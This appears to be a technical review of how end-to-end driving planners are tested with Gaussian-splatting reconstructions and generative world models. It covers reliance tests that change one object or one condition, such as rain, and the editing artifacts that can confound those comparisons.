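Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, replaced the NeRF with Gaussian splatting. Their renderer produced 89 images per second, compared with 2.6 for NeuRAD on the same graphics card. HUGSIM has over 400 scenarios based on more than 70 recordings from four datasets. It also has a library of over 100 cars reconstructed from photographs taken from all sides, so an inserted car looks reasonable from any angle.

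Some inserted vehicles try to hit the planner's car. An attacking vehicle periodically generates a set of feasible paths, predicts where the planner's car will go, and chooses the path that brings it closest to that car without hitting other traffic. In the easier scenarios, vehicles replay their recorded paths or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance.

The benchmark's HD-Score multiplies scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of scores for time to collision and comfort. The result is averaged over the run and multiplied by the share of the route completed. In the original tests, UniAD and a planner called LTF performed about equally well overall, and VAD did worse. LTF was better in easier scenarios and UniAD in most of the complex ones, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UniAD's post-processing. They also describe a common failure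 in which a planner detects the vehicle ahead but reacts only when very close to it, then turns sharply.

LTF is still competitive. On 420 HUGSIM scenarios, the planner in *VLG-Drive* (2026) beat LTF by 4.7 points out of 100, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 8.4. The interval comes from resampling the scenarios, and it may understate the uncertainty because many scenarios share a recording. The *VLG-Drive* planner beat VGGDrive by 15.2 points and DVGT-2 by 9.8, so LTF outscored both.

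AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, comes with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, according to the company. It renders them with Gaussian splatting (Radiance Fields, *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*). At every step, it renders the camera views from the car's current position, and it uses a separate ground mesh and map to check whether the car has collided or left the road, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026). NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* runs teams' planners on private scenes. It measures how long a planner can drive without causing an incident (NVIDIA, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*).

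AlpaSim could help researchers repeat Panda and colleagues' removals with Alpamayo 1's normal input instead of a single still image. NVIDIA has already run the model in closed loop on reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, and an engineer could remove a vehicle from every camera view and frame of such a scene at once.

### Crashing into a car and responding to it

All these benchmarks are stress tests, which measure whether a planner crashes or how well it drives in a difficult scene. A reliance test would instead render the same moment with and without one object and compare the two plans. In an invented example, an engineer inserts a car that crosses from the side and tests two planners, both driving at 10 m/s.

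| | Planned distance over 3 s without the crossing car | With the crossing car | Result of the closed-loop run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 12 m | 12 m | No crash |
| Planner B | 30 m | 24 m | Crash |

Planner A slows down at every junction, so the crossing car has gone by the time its own car arrives. It passes the stress test even though its plan doesn't depend on the crossing car. Planner B responds to the crossing car but brakes too gently, so it fails the stress test despite a reliance of 6 m.

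The same uncertainty affects the published scores. Without post-processing, UniAD avoided about 20% of the vehicles crossing from the side, but it might have avoided some of them even if it hadn't responded to them. A partial score is also ambiguous because v_r is based on the assumption that the car would otherwise have kept its speed, so a planner that slows down even on an empty road earns points too.

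The frontal results are more informative about what UniAD relies on. UniAD avoided a crash in 1.6% of frontal runs, which contributes 0.08 to its average score of 0.10. The remaining runs averaged only about 0.02, so UniAD hit the oncoming vehicle at almost the same speed as if it had done nothing. It may have steered slightly, but its speed can hardly have depended on the vehicle.

NeuroNCAP would need few changes to measure reliance directly. It already removes all other moving traffic, so an engineer only has to run the planner again without the inserted vehicle, using the same starting position and random seed. The vehicle also has to be missing from the images the planner receives before the test begins. The engineer would compare the first plans, before the two runs diverge. She could then vary the vehicle's distance to find when the planner begins to respond, and let both runs continue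 to see whether the planner's car crashes.

Ljungbergh et al., Zhou et al. and Seyam et al. do not report such a comparison. HUGSIM comes closest because it has easier and harder scenarios for the same recording, but these can differ in both the number of vehicles and how the vehicles behave.

Other studies compare paired runs but change the renderer or the road shape instead. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) keeps AlpaSim's traffic, physics and starting conditions fixed and replaces only the renderer, to compare reconstruction with generated video. *Cam2Sim* (2026) gives the same driving model either game-engine images or Gaussian-splatting renders of the same scenario. *TerrainForge* (2026) edits the shape of the road and compares the result with an unedited run that uses the same control input, so the comparison shows the road's effect on the vehicle's motion rather than on the planner's decisions.

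Road users that react to an edit make a stress test more realistic, but they can make a reliance test harder to interpret. *SIMSplat* (2025) inserted a truck at an intersection, and two approaching vehicles slowed and stopped in front of it. A planner might then brake for those vehicles and not for the truck. *Lao Siji* (2026) notes that other road users on the AlpaSim challenge track repeat their recorded movements. They can't get out of the test car's way, but they also can't respond to an edit, so only the edited object changes.

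A good driving score may not show that a planner uses its cameras. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that MemoryDrivoR, which plans from stored memory instead of camera images, could compete with camera-based planners on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenarios. The paper suggests this is because the 87 scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes and involve little interaction with traffic.

### How closely renders match real images

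If a planner responds differently to renders than to real images, neither kind of test shows how it would behave on the road. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured this difference by running UniAD and VAD on their 14 recordings and on unedited renders of the same drives. The detection score covers objects within VAD's range and excludes pedestrians.

| | Real images | Renders |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD: average path error over 3 s | 1.16 m | 1.24 m |
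| VAD: average path error over 3 s | 1.01 m | 1.16 m |
| UniAD: detection score | 0.490 | 0.489 |
| VAD: detection score | 0.449 | 0.413 |

They consider these differences acceptable. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds similar open-loop errors for three planners on Gaussian-splatting renders and treats this as confirmation that the renders are accurate.

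However, two plans can have similar errors and still differ. Suppose the human driver stopped after 10 m, and the planner stops after 9 m on the real images and 11 m on the renders. Both errors are 1 m, but the plans end 2 m apart. The distance between the two plans would be a better measure.

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that networks for detecting objects and mapping the road performed worse on rendered images than on real ones. The gap was larger when the renders scored worse on LPIPS and FID. Training the networks on renders or similar images reduced the gap substantially, with little or no loss of accuracy on real images.

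Planning can also suffer even when detection remains good. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested LTF on two sets of synthetic views, one for each stage of its benchmark. From the first stage to the second, LTF's ability to recognise roads and vehicles changed little, but its planning score fell more. The paper attributes most of this fall to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations rather than to rendering errors.

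Ljungbergh and colleagues make a similar argument about NeuroNCAP. Because the planners detected the inserted vehicles, the researchers attribute the crashes to situations unlike the training data. This is plausible, but a rendering error could affect the plan without affecting detection, especially in planners that take information directly from image features.

### Views, shadows and pedestrians

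Renders are most accurate near the recorded path, and *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* reports that their quality falls rapidly when a closed-loop test moves the car away from it. Lane markings are especially prone to this, because Gaussians at the wrong height can look correct from the recorded position but distorted from the next lane.

To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues force the Gaussians that represent the road to form nearly flat patches. This made renders near the recorded path slightly less accurate (27.4 dB against 28.0 dB, where higher is better). But it improved the shifted views, whose statistical difference from real images fell from 0.249 to 0.196. A check that uses only the recorded path would therefore have favoured the version with more distorted lanes. Reliance tests are less affected by this problem because they can compare plans at the recorded position, before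 the car has moved away.

Objects very close to the camera also cause errors, as Ljungbergh and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In a crash test, these errors affect the images just before impact. The recording may also show only one side of a vehicle. NeuRAD fills in the other side by assuming that vehicles are symmetrical. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to create the whole vehicle from a single view, and uses the resulting vehicles in closed-loop runs with a planner called GTRS-Dense.

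Lighting is harder to correct. HUGSIM assumes that the sun is directly overhead and places a soft dark patch under each inserted car. In a scene recorded late in the day, the inserted car would lack the long sideways shadows of the real cars. Deleting a parked car may leave its shadow behind as part of the road. In both cases, the planner might respond to the shadow mismatch rather than to the car's presence or absence. One possible control is to replace a recorded car with a library model of the same size in the same position.

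Pedestrians are the largest gap in these tests. NeuroNCAP's renderer can't handle bodies that change shape, so its scenarios include no moving pedestrians. HUGSIM also treats every moving object as rigid, which can blur people as they walk. But *SIMSplat* can edit pedestrians, with commands such as removing everyone who is crossing or inserting a jaywalker. With such a system, an engineer could delete the pedestrian at the crosswalk from every camera view at once and compare the driving network's plans before and after the edit.

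## Generating driving video that differs in one condition

To test how a planner responds to rain, an engineer needs video of the same crosswalk and traffic in dry and wet weather. She is unlikely to find both in recordings, and a reconstruction mostly keeps the weather of the original drive. She can instead use a driving world model, which generates video from conditions such as the road layout, the positions of other road users and the weather. She changes one condition, generates the video again and compares the paths the planner produces.

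### Conditions and random seeds

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by Waymo, combined a world model with an end-to-end planner. Its generator takes five conditions as input.

| Condition | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Other road users | Up to 256 boxes per frame, each with a position, size, heading and type |
| Road map | Up to 4,096 line segments, each with two end points and a type |
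| The car's own motion | Its position and orientation |
| Time of day | The direction and height of the sun |
| Weather | Rain or no rain |

The researchers calculate the sun's position from the time, date and place, because 8 pm can be bright in June and dark in December. Small networks turn all the conditions into vectors. The generator is a diffusion model, and these vectors influence every step in which it removes noise.

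NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive models take a simple animation of the lane lines, signs and object boxes as the car's camera would see them, and a written prompt that sets the weather and the look of the street (Ren, Lu and colleagues, *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, 2025). GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, takes the car's speed and the curvature of its path, boxes for other road users, and labels such as the country, the number of lanes and the state of the traffic lights (Russell, Hu and colleagues, *GAIA-2*, 2025).

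Write G for the generator, L for the layout and motion, and z for the starting noise. The engineer compares the planner's paths on

G(L, dry, z) and G(L, rain, z)

The random seed determines z, the noise that the generator turns into a picture. If two videos use different seeds, they might differ in their shopfronts or the colours of their parked cars as well as in the rain. Using the same seed removes this source of difference, but the shopfronts may still differ because the request for rain influences every step from noise to picture.

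*Drive&Gen* doesn't mention a shared seed. The paper reports averages over 5,000 scenes, where random differences largely cancel out.

The engineer can also start from a real recording. GAIA-2 learns to remove noise from mixtures of the form

τx + (1 − τ)ε

where x is a compressed video, ε is random noise and τ lies between 0 and 1. To edit a recording, the engineer adds only part of the noise and lets the model remove it under the new weather condition. With τ at 0.6, much of the original street survives in the mixture. With τ at 0.1, the model can change the weather more thoroughly but has little left to copy. Russell and colleagues show one recorded drive turned into versions with sunshine, rain, sunset, night and snow.

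### Whether a planner responds as it would to real video

Wang and colleagues assume that the layout of the road and traffic largely determines how a car should drive, while weather, lighting and the colours of cars mostly don't matter. A driving network should then produce the same plan for a recording and a generated video with the same layout.

Their planner is a vision-language model that outputs its path as a series of numbers. It can produce different paths for the same input, so the researchers sample ten paths for the real video and ten for the generated one. They then measure the distance T between the two sets by averaging, in both directions, the distance from each path to the nearest path in the other set.

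To judge whether T is large, the researchers shuffle the 20 paths into two new sets 1,000 times and recalculate the distance each time. If the ten paths on the real video end after 7 to 9 m and the ten on the generated video end after 14 to 16 m, every path is at least 5 m from its nearest neighbour in the other set. Shuffling puts long and short paths in both sets, so the distance falls sharply. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance above the original one, the scene fails the Behavior Permutation Test.

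Even if the planner treated both videos alike, about 5% of scenes would fail by chance, so the expected pass rate is at most 95%. The table also gives the planner's average deviation from the human driver's path over five seconds, and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video equivalent of FID (lower is better).

| Video | FVD | Average error | Scenes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.755 m | – |
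| Generated, same conditions | 39.9 | 0.859 m | 69.6% |
| Generated without boxes | 39.0 | 1.122 m | 55.3% |
| Generated with rain | 151.3 | 0.874 m | 69.3% |
| Generated at midnight | 493.4 | 0.876 m | 67.7% |

Without the boxes, the generator puts cars in the wrong places, yet FVD improves slightly. FVD gets much worse for rainy or nighttime scenes, mainly because both are rare in the recordings used for comparison. FVD is therefore a poor measure of whether a video is suitable for testing a planner.

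About 30% of scenes failed, six times as many as chance would produce, although Wang and colleagues describe the 69.6% pass rate as a broadly similar response. Without the boxes that tell the generator where other road users are, 55.3% of scenes still passed. One likely reason is that the planner also receives the car's past positions and speeds and a route instruction, which are the same for the real and generated videos. Giving the generator all its conditions raised the pass rate only about a third of the way from 55.3% to the 95% expected if scenes failed only by chance.

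A pass is also weak evidence for a single scene, because ten paths per video may be too few to reveal a small shift. These results come from a generator that produces 17 frames of 128 by 128 pixels, so newer models may do much better.

### Rain and darkness

The researchers then kept each scene's layout and changed only the weather or the time of day. The planner's average error was 0.858 m without rain and 0.874 m with rain. It was lowest at noon (0.865 m) and highest at midnight (0.876 m), with 6 am and 6 pm in between. They conclude that rain and darkness make the planner slightly worse.

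These effects, for which the paper gives no margin of error, are small compared with the 10 cm increase in error from using generated video at all. The ranking of the times of day by error also depends on how much of the path is measured. Over the first second, noon had the highest error.

The more interesting result comes from comparing these figures with the planner's error on real drives in rain and at night.

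| Comparison | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Real drives in rain, against all real drives | +9.9 cm |
| Generated rain, against the same scenes without rain | +1.6 cm |
| Real drives at night, against all real drives | −1.8 cm |
| Generated midnight, against the same scenes at noon | +1.1 cm |

With the traffic held fixed, the planner does slightly worse in the dark. In the real drives it does slightly better at night, which Wang and colleagues explain by the lighter traffic, which makes planning easier. Recordings alone would have given the wrong sign for the effect of darkness because they mix it with the effect of traffic.

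For rain, both comparisons have the same sign, but the difference between real drives is six times as large. The figures fit two explanations. Rainy drives may also involve harder traffic or different roads, or the generated rain may be too mild and, at such a low resolution, lack the glare and blurred lane markings that would make planning harder on a real wet street.

The error also doesn't measure reliance. If the human driver was on a dry road, a planner that sensibly slows down for rain will have a higher error. Two different plans can have the same error, as Wang and colleagues note when they introduce their permutation test, but they use the test only to compare real video with generated video. Using it to compare the generated dry and rainy versions would show more directly how often rain changes the plan.

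### Training on generated video

Wang and colleagues next used the generator for training. They trained one version of the planner for another 40,000 steps on real video, and a second version for 20,000 steps on a million generated videos and then 20,000 on real ones. Each generated video had the same conditions as a real drive, and its training target was the path the human took on that drive. The table shows each version's average error on real drives.

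| Test drives | Before further training | Real video only | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 m | 0.747 m | 0.733 m |
| Rain | 0.854 m | 0.848 m | 0.838 m |
| Night | 0.737 m | 0.733 m | 0.710 m |

Training with the generated video reduced the error by 1.8% overall, 1.2% in rain and 3.1% at night, compared with training on real video only. The paper presents this as better generalisation to unfamiliar conditions. But the gain in rain is smaller than the overall gain, so it looks like part of a general improvement rather than a specific benefit in rain. That would make sense, since the generated videos kept the original weather and so contained no extra rain.

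Ren and colleagues changed the weather and lighting. They made seven versions of each recorded clip (golden hour, morning, night, rainy, snowy, sunny and foggy) and added them to the training data of a simple planner that sees only the front camera. With 30,000 real clips, adding three generated clips for each real one reduced the planner's error from 1.307 m to 1.183 m. With 135,000 real clips, the error fell less, from 1.026 m to 0.976 m.

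Adding a few well-chosen clips also helped. The planner did badly around pedestrians and cyclists and in sharp left turns, so the team generated versions of such scenes in different weather. These made up at most 2% of the training data. The error fell from 0.774 m to 0.692 m around pedestrians and cyclists and from 1.269 m to 1.186 m in left turns, while the general error hardly changed (0.920 m to 0.923 m).

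These measured effects concern what a planner learns from training. A planner can benefit from training on snowy video without anyone knowing how far its path moves when snow appears. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it is still unclear how far photorealistic generation improves planning, beyond supplying more training data.

### What developers say their models can alter

Wayve's first model in the series took video, text and the car's actions as inputs (Hu, Russell and colleagues, *GAIA-1*, 2023). Wayve's later models and those of its competitors offer much finer control.

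| Model | What the user can alter | Main evidence its developer offers |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-2 (Wayve, 2025) | The car's speed and steering, other road users, weather, time, country, lanes, crossings, traffic lights, camera positions | Example videos, with scores for image quality, motion and the placement of road users |
| Cosmos-Drive (NVIDIA, 2025) | Road layout, other road users, the car's path; weather, lighting and unusual objects through text | Example videos, and lower errors in detectors and a planner after training |
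| GAIA-3 (Wayve, 2025) | Dangerous "what-if" events, vehicle type, visual conditions | Company statements about agreement with real drives |
| Waymo World Model (2026) | The car's actions, road layout, traffic lights, other road users; weather, time and whole scenes through text | Example videos |

The post *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model that generates camera images and laser-scanner data for driving scenes, including ones where the car meets an elephant, a tornado or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also replay a recorded drive with different actions, for example to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. The post shows the same scene at six times of day and in five kinds of weather, which is the material a reliance test needs, but it doesn't report how the planned path differed between the versions.

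Wayve makes a stronger claim for GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that results from simulated tests closely matched those from real driving in early studies, and that the model cut the rate of rejected synthetic tests fivefold. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. Such close agreement between simulated and real results, if confirmed, would address the main weakness of *Drive&Gen*'s generator. But agreement in overall driving results doesn't show that an altered video differs from the original only in the requested condition.

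### How asking for rain can change the traffic

A generator learns from recordings which things occur together. When an engineer specifies some conditions, it fills in the rest of the video with what usually accompanies them. If traffic in the recordings is slower in the rain, a request for rain may also produce cars with their brake lights on.

```
             ┌──> raindrops, grey sky, wet road ──┐
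ask for rain ┤                                    ├──> planned path
             └──> brake lights, emptier pavement ─┘
```

The engineer wants to measure how the wet road itself affects the planned path (the upper route). If the planner slows down because of the brake lights instead (the lower route), she may wrongly conclude that it is cautious on wet roads.

Holding more conditions fixed prevents some of these unintended changes. *Drive&Gen* specifies a box for each road user, so asking for rain shouldn't move the cars or remove pedestrians. But its conditions don't include brake lights or the colour of traffic lights, so these may differ between the dry and rainy versions.

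Changing the car's own motion can have side effects too. When Russell and colleagues used GAIA-2 to generate video of its own car slowing to a stop, without a starting video, the model generated a London taxi slowing down ahead. When they specified a start from standstill, it generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. Drivers in the recordings usually have a reason to stop or start, so the model adds one to the scene. An engineer who wants to change only the car's speed could therefore change other parts of the scene as well.

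The Cosmos pipeline can introduce an unintended change in the text description, before it generates any video. Ren and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each scene's description for new weather, with instructions to keep the scene and the actions the same. In their example, a few cars "are driving in the opposite direction" in the original description, but they are driving cautiously in the snowy version and slowly in the foggy one. The object boxes still fix how these cars move, so the video may well keep their original speed, but a generator that received only the text would have nothing to prevent the change.

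Developers may want to keep such links. Wayve balanced GAIA-2's training data across combinations of features, partly so that the model would learn realistic ones, such as the behaviour specific to certain types of road. This makes the generated scenes more believable. But an engineer testing one condition would prefer a model that can also generate unusual combinations, such as heavy rain with traffic moving at its dry-weather speed.

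She also has to decide which changes count as part of the rain. A wet, reflective road surely counts. Rain also slows traffic, so she should let traffic speed change if she wants to know how the planner drives on rainy days, and hold it fixed if she wants to know whether the planner responds to the rain itself.

If she finds an unwanted change, she can estimate how much it matters. Suppose the lead car's brake lights have come on in the rainy version, and the planned distance over three seconds is 24 m in the dry version and 20 m in the rainy one. If she switches the brake lights off in the rainy video and the planned distance rises to 23 m, the brake lights account for 3 m of the 4 m difference, leaving only 1 m that could be due to the rain.

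### Checking that the video obeys its conditions

Before comparing plans, the engineer should check that the generated video contains what she asked for. Russell and colleagues do this for road users. They project the requested boxes into the camera image, run a segmentation network on the generated video to find the vehicles and people, and measure the overlap. The overlap rose during GAIA-2's training, although the curve was noisy with 1,024 sample videos.

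The overlap needs a reference value. A car doesn't fill its rectangular box, so even a perfectly placed car might score only 0.8, and a lamp post in front of it would lower the score further. The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Running the same check on real recordings, with boxes from the same detector, would show how much of the remaining error comes from the generator.

If the engineer deletes the van's box, GAIA-2 may still draw a van, because during training it often received boxes for only some of the road users in a scene. In *Drive&Gen*, leaving out all the boxes changed where the cars were but didn't empty the street. To make sure a road user is gone, she has to check the output with a detector or use a method that represents empty space explicitly. *GenieDrive* (2025) takes the second approach. The user removes or inserts an object in a three-dimensional grid of occupied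 space, and the model generates the video from the edited grid.

The engineer can check motion by estimating the camera's path from the generated frames and comparing it with the path she specified. If she asked for 10 m/s over two seconds, the car should cover 20 m, so a background that moves as though it had covered 18 m is off by 2 m. The same error in both versions would do little harm to the comparison, but if only the rainy version has it, the planner may be responding to the lower apparent speed rather than the rain.

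Ren and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to filter out clips with faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, which removed 3% of the generated clips. A clip could pass with a car in the wrong lane, as long as the car looked real. Their training results offer indirect evidence about the layout. A lane detector trained on the generated videos, with the requested lanes as labels, became more accurate on real roads. Its F1 score rose from 0.532 to 0.566 in the test with 2,000 real clips, which would be hard to explain if the generator often drew the lanes in the wrong place.

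Newer work measures how well a video follows the specified conditions separately from how it looks. *CoDrive* (2026), which generates matching video for two cars in the same scene, reports controllability and the consistency of the scene and its objects alongside FVD. However, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use.

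None of these checks covers the parts of the scene that the engineer didn't specify. To check those, she could run detectors for brake lights, signal colours and pedestrians on both versions and discard pairs where the results differ.

### When to generate and when to reconstruct

Ren and colleagues argue that reconstructions are tied to what the cameras recorded, so it is hard to change the weather or light or to create new kinds of scene. Renders from reconstructions also get worse away from the recorded path, whereas Waymo says its model's scenes stay realistic there. Generation also needs less equipment. Waymo's model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes laser-scanner data, and one of the Cosmos models estimates the road layout and object boxes from online videos.

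Generated video also improved Ren and colleagues' lane detector on rainy test clips more than standard image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness. The detector scored 0.458 after training on real clips alone, 0.483 with the filters, and 0.506 with generated video.

A generator may redraw the whole scene for every change, whereas deleting a van from a reconstruction leaves the rest of the street unchanged. GAIA-2 can limit the redrawing by regenerating only a masked area, but that is a form of inpainting. Ren and colleagues note that models often draw rare events such as accidents and extreme weather badly because these seldom appear in the training data. They also cite heavy computation as a limitation of their own method.

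Errors in generated video are also hardest to detect when the event is rare. Waymo can compare a generated rainy street with many real ones, but it has few recordings of a tornado or an elephant on the road. If the planner swerves, the engineer may not know whether it responded to the elephant or to a flaw in the generated video.

A reconstruction is therefore the better choice for removing or moving a single vehicle near the recorded path. For rain, snow or darkness, the engineer will usually need a generator. She should keep every other condition it accepts the same and use the same seed for both videos. She should also generate the dry version with the same model, for the same reason that OCTET's redrawn image is a better comparison than the photograph.

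## When the edit itself changes the plan

When an engineer erases a van from a camera image and the planned path moves, the network may have responded to the patch that fills the gap as well as to the missing van, perhaps because the patch is smoother than the road around it. Such unintended marks are called artifacts. To find out how much of the movement they cause, the engineer needs a control edit, which uses the same tool but leaves the relevant content of the scene unchanged.

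### Grey patches, generated patches and retraining

Researchers who study image classifiers have faced this problem for years. To test whether a classifier relies on part of an image, early methods covered that part with grey, blur or random noise. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compared these fills with ones that depend on the surrounding pixels, including two produced by generative networks. Masking random pixels shouldn't hide what an image shows, so they did this to 1,000 images and measured the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Confidence stayed much higher with the two generative fills than with grey, blur or noise, so the crude fills themselves had disturbed the classifier.

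Crude fills also produced saliency maps that marked more of the image outside the object. Chang and colleagues suspect that such fills cause false responses in the edge detectors in a network's first layers. Generative fills reduce this problem, but their quality is limited by the model that generates them.

The researchers also found more artifacts when searching for the smallest region whose removal lowers the classifier's score than when searching for the smallest region that keeps the score high. They suggest that lowering the score is easier because an image can start to resemble any of 999 other classes. Something similar probably applies to planners. Many disturbances could shift a path by half a metre, but few would turn a plan to stop behind a van into a plan to drive on smoothly in the lane. A large change that makes sense is therefore better evidence of reliance than a small shift.

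Another approach is to make the altered images familiar by retraining the network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In one test, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
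| Original | Original | 76.68% |
| Original | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Without retraining, accuracy fell by 76 points. Retraining recovered 63 of them, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and removed the useless inputs first. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, which made the useless inputs look important. When they did retrain it, accuracy held steady until they started removing the four informative inputs.

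However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network differs from the one they set out to explain. If an engineer erases the vans from all her training data and retrains a planner, she learns whether a planner can manage without seeing vans, but the original planner may still rely on them.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, much as Li, Chan and Chen's network could have learned to treat masks as a sign of "Go". *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a bias towards blurry saliency maps. An engineer testing a finished planner has to make the edit as clean as she can and measure the effect of any traces it leaves.

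### What driving edits leave behind

An edited drive can contain several kinds of leftover evidence that the van was there.

| What remains | How it could affect the plan |
|---|---|
| Shadows and reflections | The planner may infer that a vehicle is present |
| Red glare from brake lights | The planner may slow down for a car that is no longer visible |
| Flicker between frames | A patch that changes from frame to frame may look like something moving |
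| Disagreement between cameras | The van may be gone from the front view but still visible at the edge of a side view |
| Radar or laser-scanner returns | These sensors still report a solid object where the images show empty road |
| The car's recorded motion | If the driver had already begun to brake for the van, the input still shows the car slowing down |

Manalu and colleagues avoid several of these problems by editing every view and frame and discarding scenes with visible clues. But they leave the car's past motion unchanged, so a planner that relies on the car's speed may keep braking for the erased object.

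A planner that still detects the van from leftover evidence, such as its shadow, will change its path too little, and the measured reliance will be too low. A strange patch that disturbs the planner will usually make the measured reliance too high. The two errors may partly cancel, so a plausible result doesn't show that the edit was clean.

According to *CrimEdit* (2025), simple inpainting models often draw random new objects in the gap left by a removed one. Tools trained on pairs of images with and without an object can remove the object along with some of its visual effects. In a failure case from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, an editor meant to add a stop sign also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If the planner then changes its path, the cause may be the warping or the missing cars rather than the sign.

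*VOID* (2026) describes a video tool designed to erase an object and predict how other objects would have moved without it. Something that the erased object had blocked, for example, now continues on its way. The result may be more realistic, but the changes in other objects' motion make it harder to measure how much a driving network relies on one van. Traffic that reacts in a simulator causes the same problem. The tool's first pass can also deform the objects whose motion it changes.

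### How people rated three removal tools

Manalu and colleagues chose their removal tool by asking people to judge the results. They compared ObjectClear and RORem, which edit single images, with DiffuEraser, which edits video. Five people rated 100 edited outputs, balanced by camera view and object size, on four questions using a scale from 1 to 5. They answered the first question without seeing the original image and the other three with the original and edited versions side by side.

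| Question | ObjectClear | RORem | DiffuEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| How realistic does the edited image look? | 4.45 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| How well did the tool remove the object and rebuild the background? | 4.64 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
| Are the object's shadows, reflections and similar effects gone? | 4.67 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Is the rest of the image unchanged? | 4.70 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Average | 4.61 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

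ObjectClear received the highest rating on every question. Its lead was largest for shadows and reflections, probably because it can edit beyond the object's outline.

None of the questions specifically covers flicker between frames or disagreement between cameras. This matters because ObjectClear edits each frame separately, whereas a video tool is designed to keep the filled area stable over time. The ratings therefore support choosing ObjectClear for single images more strongly than for the sequences these driving models receive.

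### Why a convincing image may still disturb a network

A driving network computes its plan from pixel values, so it may respond to differences that people don't notice when they judge whether an image shows a plausible street. Adversarial perturbations are the extreme case. An editing tool doesn't search for such perturbations, but it may still give the road a slightly different grain or sharpness from the rest of the image.

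Alpamayo 1 seems sensitive to small changes in texture, since ordinary sensor noise clearly moved nearly a fifth of its paths in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's test. An edited patch isn't the same as sensor noise, but after this result it's risky to assume the network ignores such changes.

Panda and colleagues nevertheless argue that, because the inpainting is photorealistic, they can attribute changes in Alpamayo 1's path to the removed object rather than to artifacts. They report no control edit that would test this. They also compare the network's internal features at the removed object's position in the original and edited images. In the part of the network that processes images, the difference is about −10⁻⁷, and they take the negative sign to mean that the filled area is more consistent than the original.

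This interpretation doesn't seem right. Their measure, 1 minus the cosine similarity, can't be negative, and 10⁻⁷ is about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Taken literally, the numbers would mean that the network represents a bus and the empty road that replaced it almost identically. A mistake in the comparison is more likely. For example, it may have used image positions from a camera whose input was zero in both runs. Either way, the result doesn't show that the edits were harmless.

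### Editing something that shouldn't matter

The most direct control is to run the same tool on an empty patch of road the same size as the van and at a similar distance. If replacing ordinary asphalt with generated asphalt changes the planned path, the tool's artifacts are at least partly responsible. The patch should also be about as close to the car's path as the van was, because artifacts at the edge of the image may have little effect on the planner.

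Manalu and colleagues apply this principle to text by subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase, but they report no equivalent for their image edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports one outside driving, for a model that judges whether a sentence fits an image. For 500 images, the researchers had an editor remove an object in one version and preserve everything in another. They then measured how far the model's answer probabilities shifted, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

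| | Editor told to change nothing | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains: average shift | 0.0348 | 0.0960 |
| Model answers, then explains: changed answers | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Model reasons, then answers: average shift | 0.0787 | 0.1381 |
| Model reasons, then answers: changed answers | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing objects had a clearly larger effect than the control edit, so editing artifacts alone don't explain the results. But the control edit, which was supposed to have no effect, still shifted the plan 36% as much as removal did when the model answered first, and 57% as much when it reasoned first. Without the control, the full effect of removal might have seemed to come from the missing objects.

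Even this control may underestimate the artifacts. An editor that leaves the image unchanged doesn't have to invent what was behind an object, which is the hardest part of removal. Filling an empty patch of road is closer to the real edit, but the editor can often continue the surrounding asphalt, while removing a van may require it to fill in a kerb, a doorway and half a parked bicycle.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) used a different control in an early test of PilotNet, a network that outputs a steering angle. The researchers shifted only the pixels around objects that their method had marked as important, then only the remaining pixels, and finally the whole image. Shifting the marked objects changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest had a much smaller effect. Both partial shifts break the image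 along the same borders, so the broken edges can't easily explain the difference. The experiment shows that the marked areas as a group affected the steering, but not how much each object contributed.

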